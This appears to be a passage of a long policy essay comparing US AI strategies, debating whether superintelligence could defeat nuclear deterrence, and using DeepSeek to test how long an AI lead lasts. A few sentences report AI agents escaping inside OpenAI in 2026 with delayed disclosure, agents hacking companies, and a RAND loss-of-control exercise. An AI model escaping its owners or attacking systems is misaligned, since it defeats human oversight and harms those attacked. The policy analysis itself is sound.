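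For now, the United States may be growing less resilient. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. This is a drawback of the rapid adoption that Ding's followers recommend. A power company that runs its grid with AI has more to lose when the AI fails, unless its staff can still run the grid without it.

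### Paying now to keep options open

RAND's Freedom of Action strategy is for a government that doesn't know which forecast to believe. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd 2025) made an early case for this kind of planning. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but mostly hadn't planned for the worst that might follow.

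Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the strategy in September 2026. The best policy depends on five questions that nobody can answer yet, as Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 473*:

| Open question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
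| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy it | Restrain it, or protect civilisation some other way |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperate | Only coercion can impose restraint |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Going it alone may make sense, if the United States can stay ahead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can a state suppress other AI programmes? | Threats to stop them become possible | Some will press ahead even if others hold back |

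RAND describes seven strategies that could suit different answers. The United States could dominate AI, develop it jointly with a group that includes China, or coordinate informally while preparing for accidents. It could seek a worldwide moratorium, or it could stop its own most advanced work and threaten to destroy foreign projects that continued, a more one-sided approach than MAIM. It could let markets move as fast as possible and trust that useful products will also be safe. If everything else failed, it could build remote, self-sustaining settlements to keep some people alive and free.

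Under Freedom of Action, the government would spend now on measures that would help with several of these. It would fund AI safety research and prepare society for disruption. It would also learn who has how much computing power, develop ways to verify agreements, overhaul its security agencies and write emergency plans. The first steps resemble the two prerequisites that Predd and colleagues thought rival camps could share: an arrangement in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough security among competitors to make that arrangement possible.

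Early work on verification could make a later moratorium possible. If engineers need five years to develop reliable inspections, they would have to start in 2026 for a president to have them available for a moratorium in 2031. Some money would be wasted if no president ever wanted one.

But the government's options won't stay open indefinitely, because companies keep training more capable models while it prepares. If dangerous AI is two years away, inspections that will be ready in five years won't help. Continuing to build AI while deciding whether to build it is close to choosing acceleration. Clark thinks current American policy is also close to acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts or brakes.

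Freedom of Action also has two aims, American advantage and human survival, which can conflict. Suppose an American company discovers a better way to control AI. Giving it to China would make everyone safer, but it might also help China catch up. A president with more options would still have to decide which aim to put first. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* describes this kind of conflict using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to anyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that come from a person's role, such as an official's duty to a country. Nagel thought both kinds were legitimate and the tension between them was permanent.

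### Six strategies for one country

Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, described six model strategies, each built around a different goal, that can be used to compare all these proposals. They argued that even after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the United States had AI policies but little in the way of a comprehensive national strategy. The goals below follow a summary written by ChatGPT, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, so their wording is approximate. The matches between proposals and strategies are also rough.

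| Goal | Closest proposals |
|---|---|
| Lead in AI technology, responsibly | Aschenbrenner's national project; Amodei's coalition of democracies |
| Spread AI through the American economy | Ding; Horowitz and Kahn |
| Make America the hub of the world's AI networks | Kahl and Mitre, on supplying other countries |
| Keep AI safe at home | Amodei's domestic law; much of Mazarr's resilience |
| Share the benefits among Americans | Part of Freedom of Action |
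| Share the benefits with the world | Amodei's offer to countries that join the coalition |

MAIM and MIRI's treaty don't fit anywhere in the table, because the six goals are things the United States might want to achieve, while sabotage and treaties are ways to stop somebody from building something. AGI Rideout, whose goal is survival, doesn't fit well either. Less than a year later, RAND's seven strategies did include a moratorium and threats against foreign projects. RAND was answering a different question by then, but it was also taking the AI-risk community's proposals seriously as options for a government.

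The fifth goal gets the least attention in the wider debate, but it may affect all the others. Predd and colleagues began a series of RAND games, and players in 26 later sessions on economic disruption had to consider a period when public trust, the economy and technical control of AI might all collapse. A government in that position would struggle to protect its data centres or negotiate with Beijing, whichever strategy it had chosen.

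### Would a faster race be safer?

Mazarr assumes that AI will keep advancing, and Frelinger and Mueller don't propose slowing it. In the 2025 collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and Miles Brundage disagreed on the separate question of whether it would be safer for AI to advance quickly.

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten that period, as long as governments could track it through published test results and the size and electricity use of computing clusters.

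Kreps also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage once it exists. A government could use it to simulate how a blockade would affect a rival's politics, or how the rival might interpret a military exercise. If several governments ran such simulations on similar assumptions, they might misread one another less. She accepts that the systems could make mistakes, that leaders might trust their output too much, and that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive.

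Brundage replies that competition is already making companies careless. Some once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often got only days or weeks to test them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. As armies adopt AI, Brundage expects countries to behave similarly. He worries about a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems react to each other faster than any leader can stop them.

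He wants common safety standards, ways to check them and incentives to comply. Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel of states and firms might supply these. He suggests that the superpowers might even have an interest in each other's AI being secure, just as each would generally prefer its rival's nuclear weapons to be well guarded. His suggestion supports Mazarr's advice on data centres over that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

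Part of the disagreement comes from different timelines. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up could spare the world decades of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, speeding up would spare the world little uncertainty and would mostly take time away from safety work.

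Kreps's historical case is also better evidence for openness than for speed. American satellites began photographing Soviet missile sites in 1960, and they reduced uncertainty more than building missiles faster had. The collection's editors ask whether competition would make states less open, which would undermine her proposal. The incidents of 2026 suggest that it might. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that agents began to escape inside OpenAI in May, but that outsiders didn't learn how serious the events were until August. Kreps could fairly reply that she was warning about this kind of secrecy. But the secrecy occurred during very fast progress, so speed alone doesn't bring openness.

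### When the lead is decisive or nobody is in control

AGI Rideout works only if the country that is behind can counter new weapons in time. Suppose a rival needs 24 months to design and deploy a weapon, American spies notice it after six, and a countermeasure takes another 15. The United States is ready with three months to spare. Now suppose the rival's superior AI cuts its time to 12 months, while weaker American AI cuts the time for a countermeasure to ten. The countermeasure arrives in month 16, four months too late. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how riding out can work against a modest lead and fail against a larger one. The anonymous reviewer similarly objects that self-improving AI could pull ahead faster than any institution can adapt.

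Reaching AGI after a rival would harm a country but need not be fatal. A country with a secure second strike could deter an invasion even if it were far behind in AI, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this. If he is right, it makes sense to endure a rival's lead, even a large one. But if superintelligence brings the decisive military advantage that Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness*, resilience mostly delays defeat, and the United States would have had to win the race or stop its rival earlier by sabotage or treaty. Still, a country that tries to win can't be sure that it will, so it has good reason to protect its nuclear forces and data centres.

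These strategies are less suited to loss of control, because an AI that has escaped its owners may have nothing that retaliation could threaten. Resilience would still help against limited incidents. Predd and colleagues report that, after a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, participants wanted tools to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before any such crisis. These measures would have helped against agents like those that hacked companies in 2026, but they would probably do little against a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which could look for whatever the planners had missed.

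Mazarr's promise could make such an emergency worse. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful AI, the United States would already have promised not to attack the data centre, and China might have made it very hard to destroy. Washington would have to rely on Beijing to notice the problem, admit it and shut the system down. Beijing would have strong reason to do so, since the danger would start on its own territory, but its officials might find out too late or hide the failure, as governments have done with other accidents.

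The two governments could instead protect data centres against outsiders and let either side order an emergency shutdown, much like the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They would have to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, and each would worry that the other might use the switch to halt a project simply because it was succeeding.

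## Would superintelligence let one state dominate a nuclear-armed rival?

Aschenbrenner argues for racing and Hendrycks and colleagues argue for sabotage, but both arguments assume that the owner of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else. Situational Awareness compares the military advantage to that of nuclear weapons. But the rivals that matter most already have nuclear weapons, and a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is hard to coerce, however good the enemy's AI is.

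Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argued that who wins the race to AGI matters less than how AGI affects the nuclear deterrent. They argued that the winner won't rule the world if the deterrent stays intact, but that everyone is in danger if AGI undermines it, because frightened governments will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. Six months later, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon made a detailed case that the deterrent would survive. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, and he intends his argument to cover that whole range.

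### Wrestling matches and auctions

Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the population. Fearon, following the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks nuclear weapons changed politics so much because they removed that step, allowing a country to destroy its enemy's capital even while losing on every front.

He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and serious conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few weapons, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. A state that loses on the battlefield can keep bidding because it still has its missiles.

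Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's. Without nuclear weapons, it would need a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. With them, it is fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has failed to stop it from developing more. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the United States would be much stronger in a conventional fight, but Kim could still run the same risk of nuclear war to stay in power.

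The North Korean example shows that even a small capacity to retaliate can deter an invasion. But it is weak evidence about whether a country's means of retaliation would survive a superintelligent attacker, because North Korea's small arsenal is probably among the easiest to destroy. Fearon's claim about AI concerns countries that have worked to protect their weapons. He argues that to dominate such a country, a state would need either to disarm it in a first strike or to stop nearly everything it launches.

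### Destroying every weapon at once

Strategists call a completely successful disarming attack a "splendid first strike". The attacker has to find and destroy submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers that may be in the air and warheads in deep bunkers, all at nearly the same moment.

Submarines are the hardest part of a rival's nuclear arsenal to find and destroy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, who wrote a 2025 Foreign Affairs article on AI and nuclear deterrence, were interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy said that seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels further, but the ocean distorts it, and shipping makes the background noisier every year. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each can carry up to 200 warheads, so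 an attacker who misses even one submarine has probably not won in any meaningful sense.

Even a small chance of failure against each weapon can also make complete success unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a country keeps 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and that an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, and on average two weapons would survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would have to fail no more than about once in 1,900 attempts.

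If failures tend to occur together, that calculation overstates the chance that at least one of the defender's weapons survives. An AI that discovers a new way to detect submarines may well find all of them, or miss many for the same reason. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker's method works perfectly and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that gives each weapon a 10% chance of surviving. The attacker still has a 99% chance of destroying any given weapon, and two still survive on average. But the chance of destroying all 200 is now about 90%. If the method is flawed, about 20 weapons survive.

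So multiplying probabilities doesn't settle the matter, and Fearon's argument depends more on testing. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on guesses about the rival's forces, and the attacker couldn't reliably tell whether the resulting 90% estimate was right. This argument is mostly convincing, though a navy could check part of the plan in peacetime by tracking the rival's submarines for months and seeing whether they returned to port where its AI predicted. It couldn't check how the submarines would behave in a crisis, or whether every weapon aimed at them would work.

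The defender can also make its weapons harder to find, often cheaply. It can spread them among submarines, trucks and aircraft, so that no single method finds them all. It can build dummy launchers, hang netting over roads, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A commander can choose a route by tossing a coin, which no intelligence can predict without the relevant information. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't hunt them.

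### Whether better computers could see through the fog

Fearon relies partly on the work of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who published a book on AI and nuclear war in 2023. American officers have long hoped that computers would lift the fog of war. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons for thinking that more sensors won't be enough.

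One problem is that an AI's data may be wrong. Sensors break and enemies plant false information, so the AI needs some theory of which reports to discount. It can't get that theory simply by collecting more reports, because those could be false too.

The other reason is computational. If a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks twice, an hour apart, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in the first picture with those in the second. A good algorithm doesn't have to try them all. But as more sensors add pictures, radar tracks and radio intercepts, the work of combining them can grow faster than the supply of computing power, and the result is useless for targeting if the trucks have moved by the time it arrives.

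Lin admires the book but sees two ways around the second problem. The mathematics describes the worst case, and real battlefields may usually be easier. Commanders may also be satisfied with an approximate answer, which often takes far less computation. Both points help an ordinary army more than a state planning a first strike, because the defender in a first strike will be trying to create the worst case and an approximate answer may not be enough. A general can win a battle with a picture of the enemy that is 95% right, but a first strike that destroys 95% of a rival's 200 nuclear weapons leaves it with ten.

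Geist's computational argument is weaker than one based on the laws of physics. When computer scientists call a problem intractable, they are usually assuming that a much faster algorithm doesn't exist. They often can't prove this, so a superintelligence might find one.

Geist's point about countermeasures seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on any limit to what computers can do. The defender knows its own forces and can test decoys against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what it will meet. When radar made bombers visible, air forces flew them lower and dropped strips of metal to confuse the operators. Geist expects AI to give similar help to the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Geist sees AI as a "fog of war machine" that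 makes deception more effective and helps deterrence hold, while they fear that superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible.

This argument is strongest if both sides have AI of roughly similar quality. If only the attacker has superintelligence, the defender has weaker tools for hiding, although coin tosses and netting work just as well without AI.

### Blocking the retaliation

An attacker could block the order to fire the missiles rather than destroy them. According to the interview's summary, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this may be the most plausible way for AI to undermine a deterrent. A bunker 700 metres underground is safe from missiles, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more exposed.

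Fearon proposes that states isolate their nuclear command networks from all others and use codes printed on paper. He adds that cutting a rival's communications only gains the attacker some time, because it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival repaired the damage. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons can work with 1950s technology and aren't connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly.

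Isolating computers from the internet doesn't fully protect them. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. But it damaged machines in a single enrichment programme over months, and Iran was soon enriching again. A disarming cyberattack would have to reach almost every submarine, bunker and launcher on the same day.

Near-perfect missile defence looks harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the objects a defence has to track. Even if AI solved these problems, a state could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep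 into Russia before using them to attack airfields. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could try to hide small nuclear devices in its rival's cities.

This is reassuring about dominance, but not about the risk of nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib describe other steps a frightened government might take to preserve its deterrent, each of which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. It could give more officers the authority to launch, in case assassins killed the president. It could build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the order. It could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and damage the global climate, which no missile defence could prevent. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore the deterrent would also be dangerous.

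### What a large lead would still buy

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than they protect its interests abroad. The American arsenal didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Washington could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a country it had no treaty obligation to defend. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to win such conflicts more often, and perhaps to start more of them. If China won the race to AGI, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory but might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

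Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even conventional victories would be easy. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger considers the two obvious advantages AGI would have in war, better decisions and faster ones.

Better decisions help less than one might expect because good opponents avoid being predictable. Germany famously outwitted France in 1940, but if French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they might have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI might have picked out the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed. And when an army has dug in, dispersed and hidden itself, even the best plan for breaking through its defences involves heavy losses.

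Factories would limit how fast an army could advance with AI-controlled drone swarms. The army would constantly lose drones to countermeasures like the jammers and nets that each side used in Ukraine. Weisiger also recalls that the United States beat the opposing armies in Afghanistan and Iraq but then could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

Most of Weisiger's examples involve opponents who could learn at about the same speed. Russia and Ukraine keep copying each other's drones because each has months to study the last model. If one side's AI designed a new drone every week and its factories could keep up, the other side might always be building defences against an obsolete weapon. Weisiger is right that the factories would then matter as much as the intelligence, but a state that had automated its research might well be automating its factories too.

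Fearon also concedes that AI could give one side a military advantage in some cases. He expects it to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under accurate fire. But he says China might use AI-guided missiles to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He adds that one side might have a great advantage for a time if its AI could remove every intruder from its own networks while shutting down the enemy's communications, though he isn't sure this is realistic.

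"Dominance" covers several outcomes. A state might win a war over Taiwan, sell AI to most of the world, or dictate terms to Beijing, and a lead big enough for the first two might not be enough for the third. Aschenbrenner's case for racing almost regardless of the consequences depends on something close to the third. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for examining how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Looking at mechanisms separately is better than assuming that whoever builds AGI first wins everything.

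### Methods nobody has listed

Fearon reviews proposed ways of disarming a nuclear power and finds countermeasures to most of them. An obvious objection is that millions of automated researchers might find a way nobody has thought of. When Rodriguez asked how AI could most plausibly find submarines, Winter-Levy raised this possibility first.

Rendall and colleagues quote the political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who wrote that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. On this view, humans trying to work out whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them without knowing that rifles exist.

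The reply also weakens Fearon's argument that nobody can predict events that depend on countless hidden interactions. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a LessWrong post about the limits of prediction, answered that an expert pinball player can't foresee the ball's whole path but keeps it where they can still control it. Similarly, an attacker wouldn't need to predict where every submarine will be next month if it could get a faulty spare part into the whole fleet.

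Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He illustrates it with an imaginary exchange. An opponent suggests that AGI could hack the systems that control nuclear weapons, and Fearon answers that the defender would isolate them. The opponent then suggests that perhaps AGI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who run them, or the country's leaders. Fearon has no answer to that, but he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. If AGI built a perfect missile shield, he argues, the defender would smuggle its bombs in. When the opponent suggests that perhaps AGI could catch every smuggler, Fearon replies that this "would really be something".

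His serious point is that if people may assume that superintelligence can do anything physics allows, they can't compare one policy with another. Threats would be endless and every defence would fail. The only rational course would be to destroy all AI work immediately, by force if necessary. Racing wouldn't make sense either, because no state could safely trust its own leaders with such power.

This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner, whose strategy requires superintelligence to be strong enough to disarm China but manageable enough for Congress and the courts to control. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the worldwide ban they propose is close to the conclusion Fearon presents as absurd.

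Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are right about the logic, but their main concern is an AI that escapes human control, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that. His chapter is about whether one government could use AI to conquer another. People who think it could ought to name at least one method and explain how it would get past the likely countermeasures. Without that, the possibility of unknown methods is a reason not to be certain that deterrence will last, but not much reason to expect it to fail by any particular date, or to think that the country that wins the race will be the one that finds them.

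### If AI improves faster than defenders adapt

Countermeasures might come too late, as they might under AGI Rideout, and this seems a more serious problem for Fearon's argument than godlike AI. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can protect their weapons. If it does, even for a year or two, a previously safe deterrent could be vulnerable until countermeasures caught up. A fast intelligence explosion could cause this, but so could ordinary progress if a state's bureaucracy responded slowly enough.

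Some advances would also be easier for rivals to notice than others. Covering the seabed with sensors or building a huge missile shield would give them years of warning, but a state could secretly use AI to analyse the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. Truck-mounted missiles are a likely first target for this analysis. The United States probably has more data on them than its analysts can read, and China's parades in Beijing provide photographs of its launchers for training a model. AI is already good at finding a few vehicles in a mass of images.

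*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could change the logic of deterrence that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Military planners have long considered attacking an enemy's nuclear forces. A successful attack could start and end a war within hours, leaving the victim at the attacker's mercy.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that a bid for dominance would be a huge gamble, even in a fast intelligence explosion. Armed forces would have to test new systems, rewrite their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the target. Lalwani says that even if a president were told that an AI knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, the president might not believe it or might not be willing to risk American cities on it. When the United States was the only country with nuclear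 weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack.

That precedent is encouraging, but the United States had few bombs then and could not be sure of winning quickly with them. A president's doubts might also fade with experience. If an AI had been right about every other military question for two years, the president would give its assessment of submarines more weight than any adviser's. The president could still be wrong to trust it, since finding submarines that are trying to hide from a superintelligence is a different problem from the ones it had gotten right.

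These arguments suggest that lasting dominance over a well-armed nuclear power is unlikely, and that a dangerous period of a few months or years is considerably more likely. China could shorten such a period by adding decoys and dispersing its launchers in advance, which would cost far less than an AI race.

### Believing in a disarming strike

Mueller warned that fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if the strike is impossible, so he thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than its actual capabilities. A state that fears a first strike may act on a suspicion, even though a state planning one would want to be nearly certain of success.

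No sane president would attack with only a 13% chance of destroying all 200 weapons. But the rival's leaders don't know the odds. If they hear of an American AI breakthrough, they may assume the US can now disarm them and put their missiles on higher alert, or bomb a data centre while they still can. Brundage warns that a state in this position could feel it had to strike first.

The danger would be greatest in a crisis that began over something else. Fearon thinks a planned first strike outside a crisis is unlikely, because leaders would seldom see enough to gain from it. He is more worried about a confrontation in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch their own. They also expect AI to make the balance of power harder to judge, because governments can't measure the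 quality of a rival's AI the way they can count its missiles, and a country may not know that a secret cyberattack has already weakened it.

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, the war he thinks unnecessary could still happen. His argument would help prevent it only if officials in Beijing, Moscow and Washington believed it. They would be more likely to believe it if they could see that their own weapons were safe from attack, which is why he wants states to strengthen their ability to retaliate.

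Horowitz (2026) suggests a second reason to want nuclear powers to feel secure, which is that the more confident they are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has a motive to let a computer decide when to fire them. An American strategy that openly seeks superintelligence to disarm China would give Beijing that motive years before anyone knew whether the plan could work.

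## Can a lead in AI be kept? DeepSeek as a test

A state that hoped to disarm a nuclear rival with superintelligence would have to act before the rival caught up. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of two years. Outsiders can check whether a lead can last that long more easily than they can check most claims in this debate, because they can compare the models that companies release. The best-known test came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025.

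### What each account predicted

In 2024 there were good reasons to expect the American lead to grow. Each generation of models cost several times more to train than the last. Washington had restricted China's access to the best AI chips since October 2022, and the leading American companies had mostly stopped publishing their methods. A rival with too few chips and no access to those methods should fall further behind as training costs rose. For this reason, Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies depended on controlling chips. Aschenbrenner, who feared theft, wanted to secure the methods as well.

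The other possibility was that China would be a fast follower, a competitor that soon matches the leader at lower cost. This fits Ding's view that too many firms work on a general-purpose technology for one country to keep it to itself. Knowledge spreads when engineers change jobs and researchers publish papers. Even if a method is secret, a product that uses it shows competitors that it works, so they can skip many of the failed experiments. On this account, the leader stays only months ahead however much it spends.

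Aschenbrenner estimates that training becomes ten times more effective each year. At that rate, a follower that knows every method but has a third of the leader's chips would reach the leader's present level in roughly six months, once its own training had become three times more effective. With half the chips it would take less than four months, with a tenth a year, and with a hundredth two years. A lag of a few months is therefore to be expected if methods spread freely and chips still matter. The two accounts can be close on the size of the present lag, and they differ mainly over whether it will grow.

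### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about eight weeks. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the first export controls. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek pointed out that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the rest of the company's chips.

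A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview in September 2024, but it hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek published its method along with R1's weights. It later said that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000.

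DeepSeek's two reports give these scores, as percentages of problems solved:

| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on all three tests but trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on science and software. R1 was roughly level with o1. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, apparently because investors concluded that good AI would need fewer chips.

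### Two readings of the same facts

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse, which he thought was worth another factor of two, so a training cost about an eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 should have cost about $5 million, which is close to DeepSeek's figure.

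The conclusion depends on the guess of a fourfold yearly gain. Amodei mentions that in 2020 his own team estimated a yearly gain of only 1.68 times from better algorithms. At that rate, the same calculation gives about $12 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend by a factor of two. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had been arguing for stricter export controls. But he was right that people were wrong to compare the cost of a single training run with the billions that American companies spend in total.

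Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. That was perhaps a half to a third of what a major American AI company had. Some were H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and others were H20s, which were still legal. Any H100s must have been smuggled. Amodei thought export controls could never have kept out a few tens of thousands of chips. The controls were supposed to stop China from getting the millions of chips he expected human-level AI to require in 2026 or 2027, and he thought it would be very hard to smuggle $100 billion worth of hardware.

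Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek did write special software to work around the H800's slow connections, which engineers with unrestricted chips had less reason to do. Amodei replied that DeepSeek wasn't much shorter of chips than its American competitors, so scarcity was not the main cause of its inventions. He also expected companies in both countries to adopt these efficiencies and spend the savings on larger models, in which case the side with more chips would keep its advantage.

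R1 is better evidence of fast following than V3 because OpenAI had kept its method secret, and DeepSeek still produced a comparable model about four months after o1-preview. Amodei attributed this to reinforcement learning having only just begun to scale. Raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to catch up, but he expected this to end quickly as spending rose into the hundreds of millions.

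Models with downloadable weights were also catching up faster. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, they did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when it was well over a year old. V3 nearly matched GPT-4o seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5 on the firm's scale.

V3 and R1 were not enough to settle which of the two accounts was right. A company with a half to a third of the leader's chips should be four to six months behind even if it knows every method, and R1 was about that far behind. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind, somewhat longer than the shortage of chips would explain. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could train a model close to the frontier and that secrecy had given OpenAI very little extra time. Nobody outside the company knows what it spent on the research behind V3, so its success does not show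 that following the leader is cheap. Only later, more expensive models could show whether the gap would widen.

### The gap in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights were published. R1 was 130 days behind by this measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

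Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for hacking skills. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

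| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

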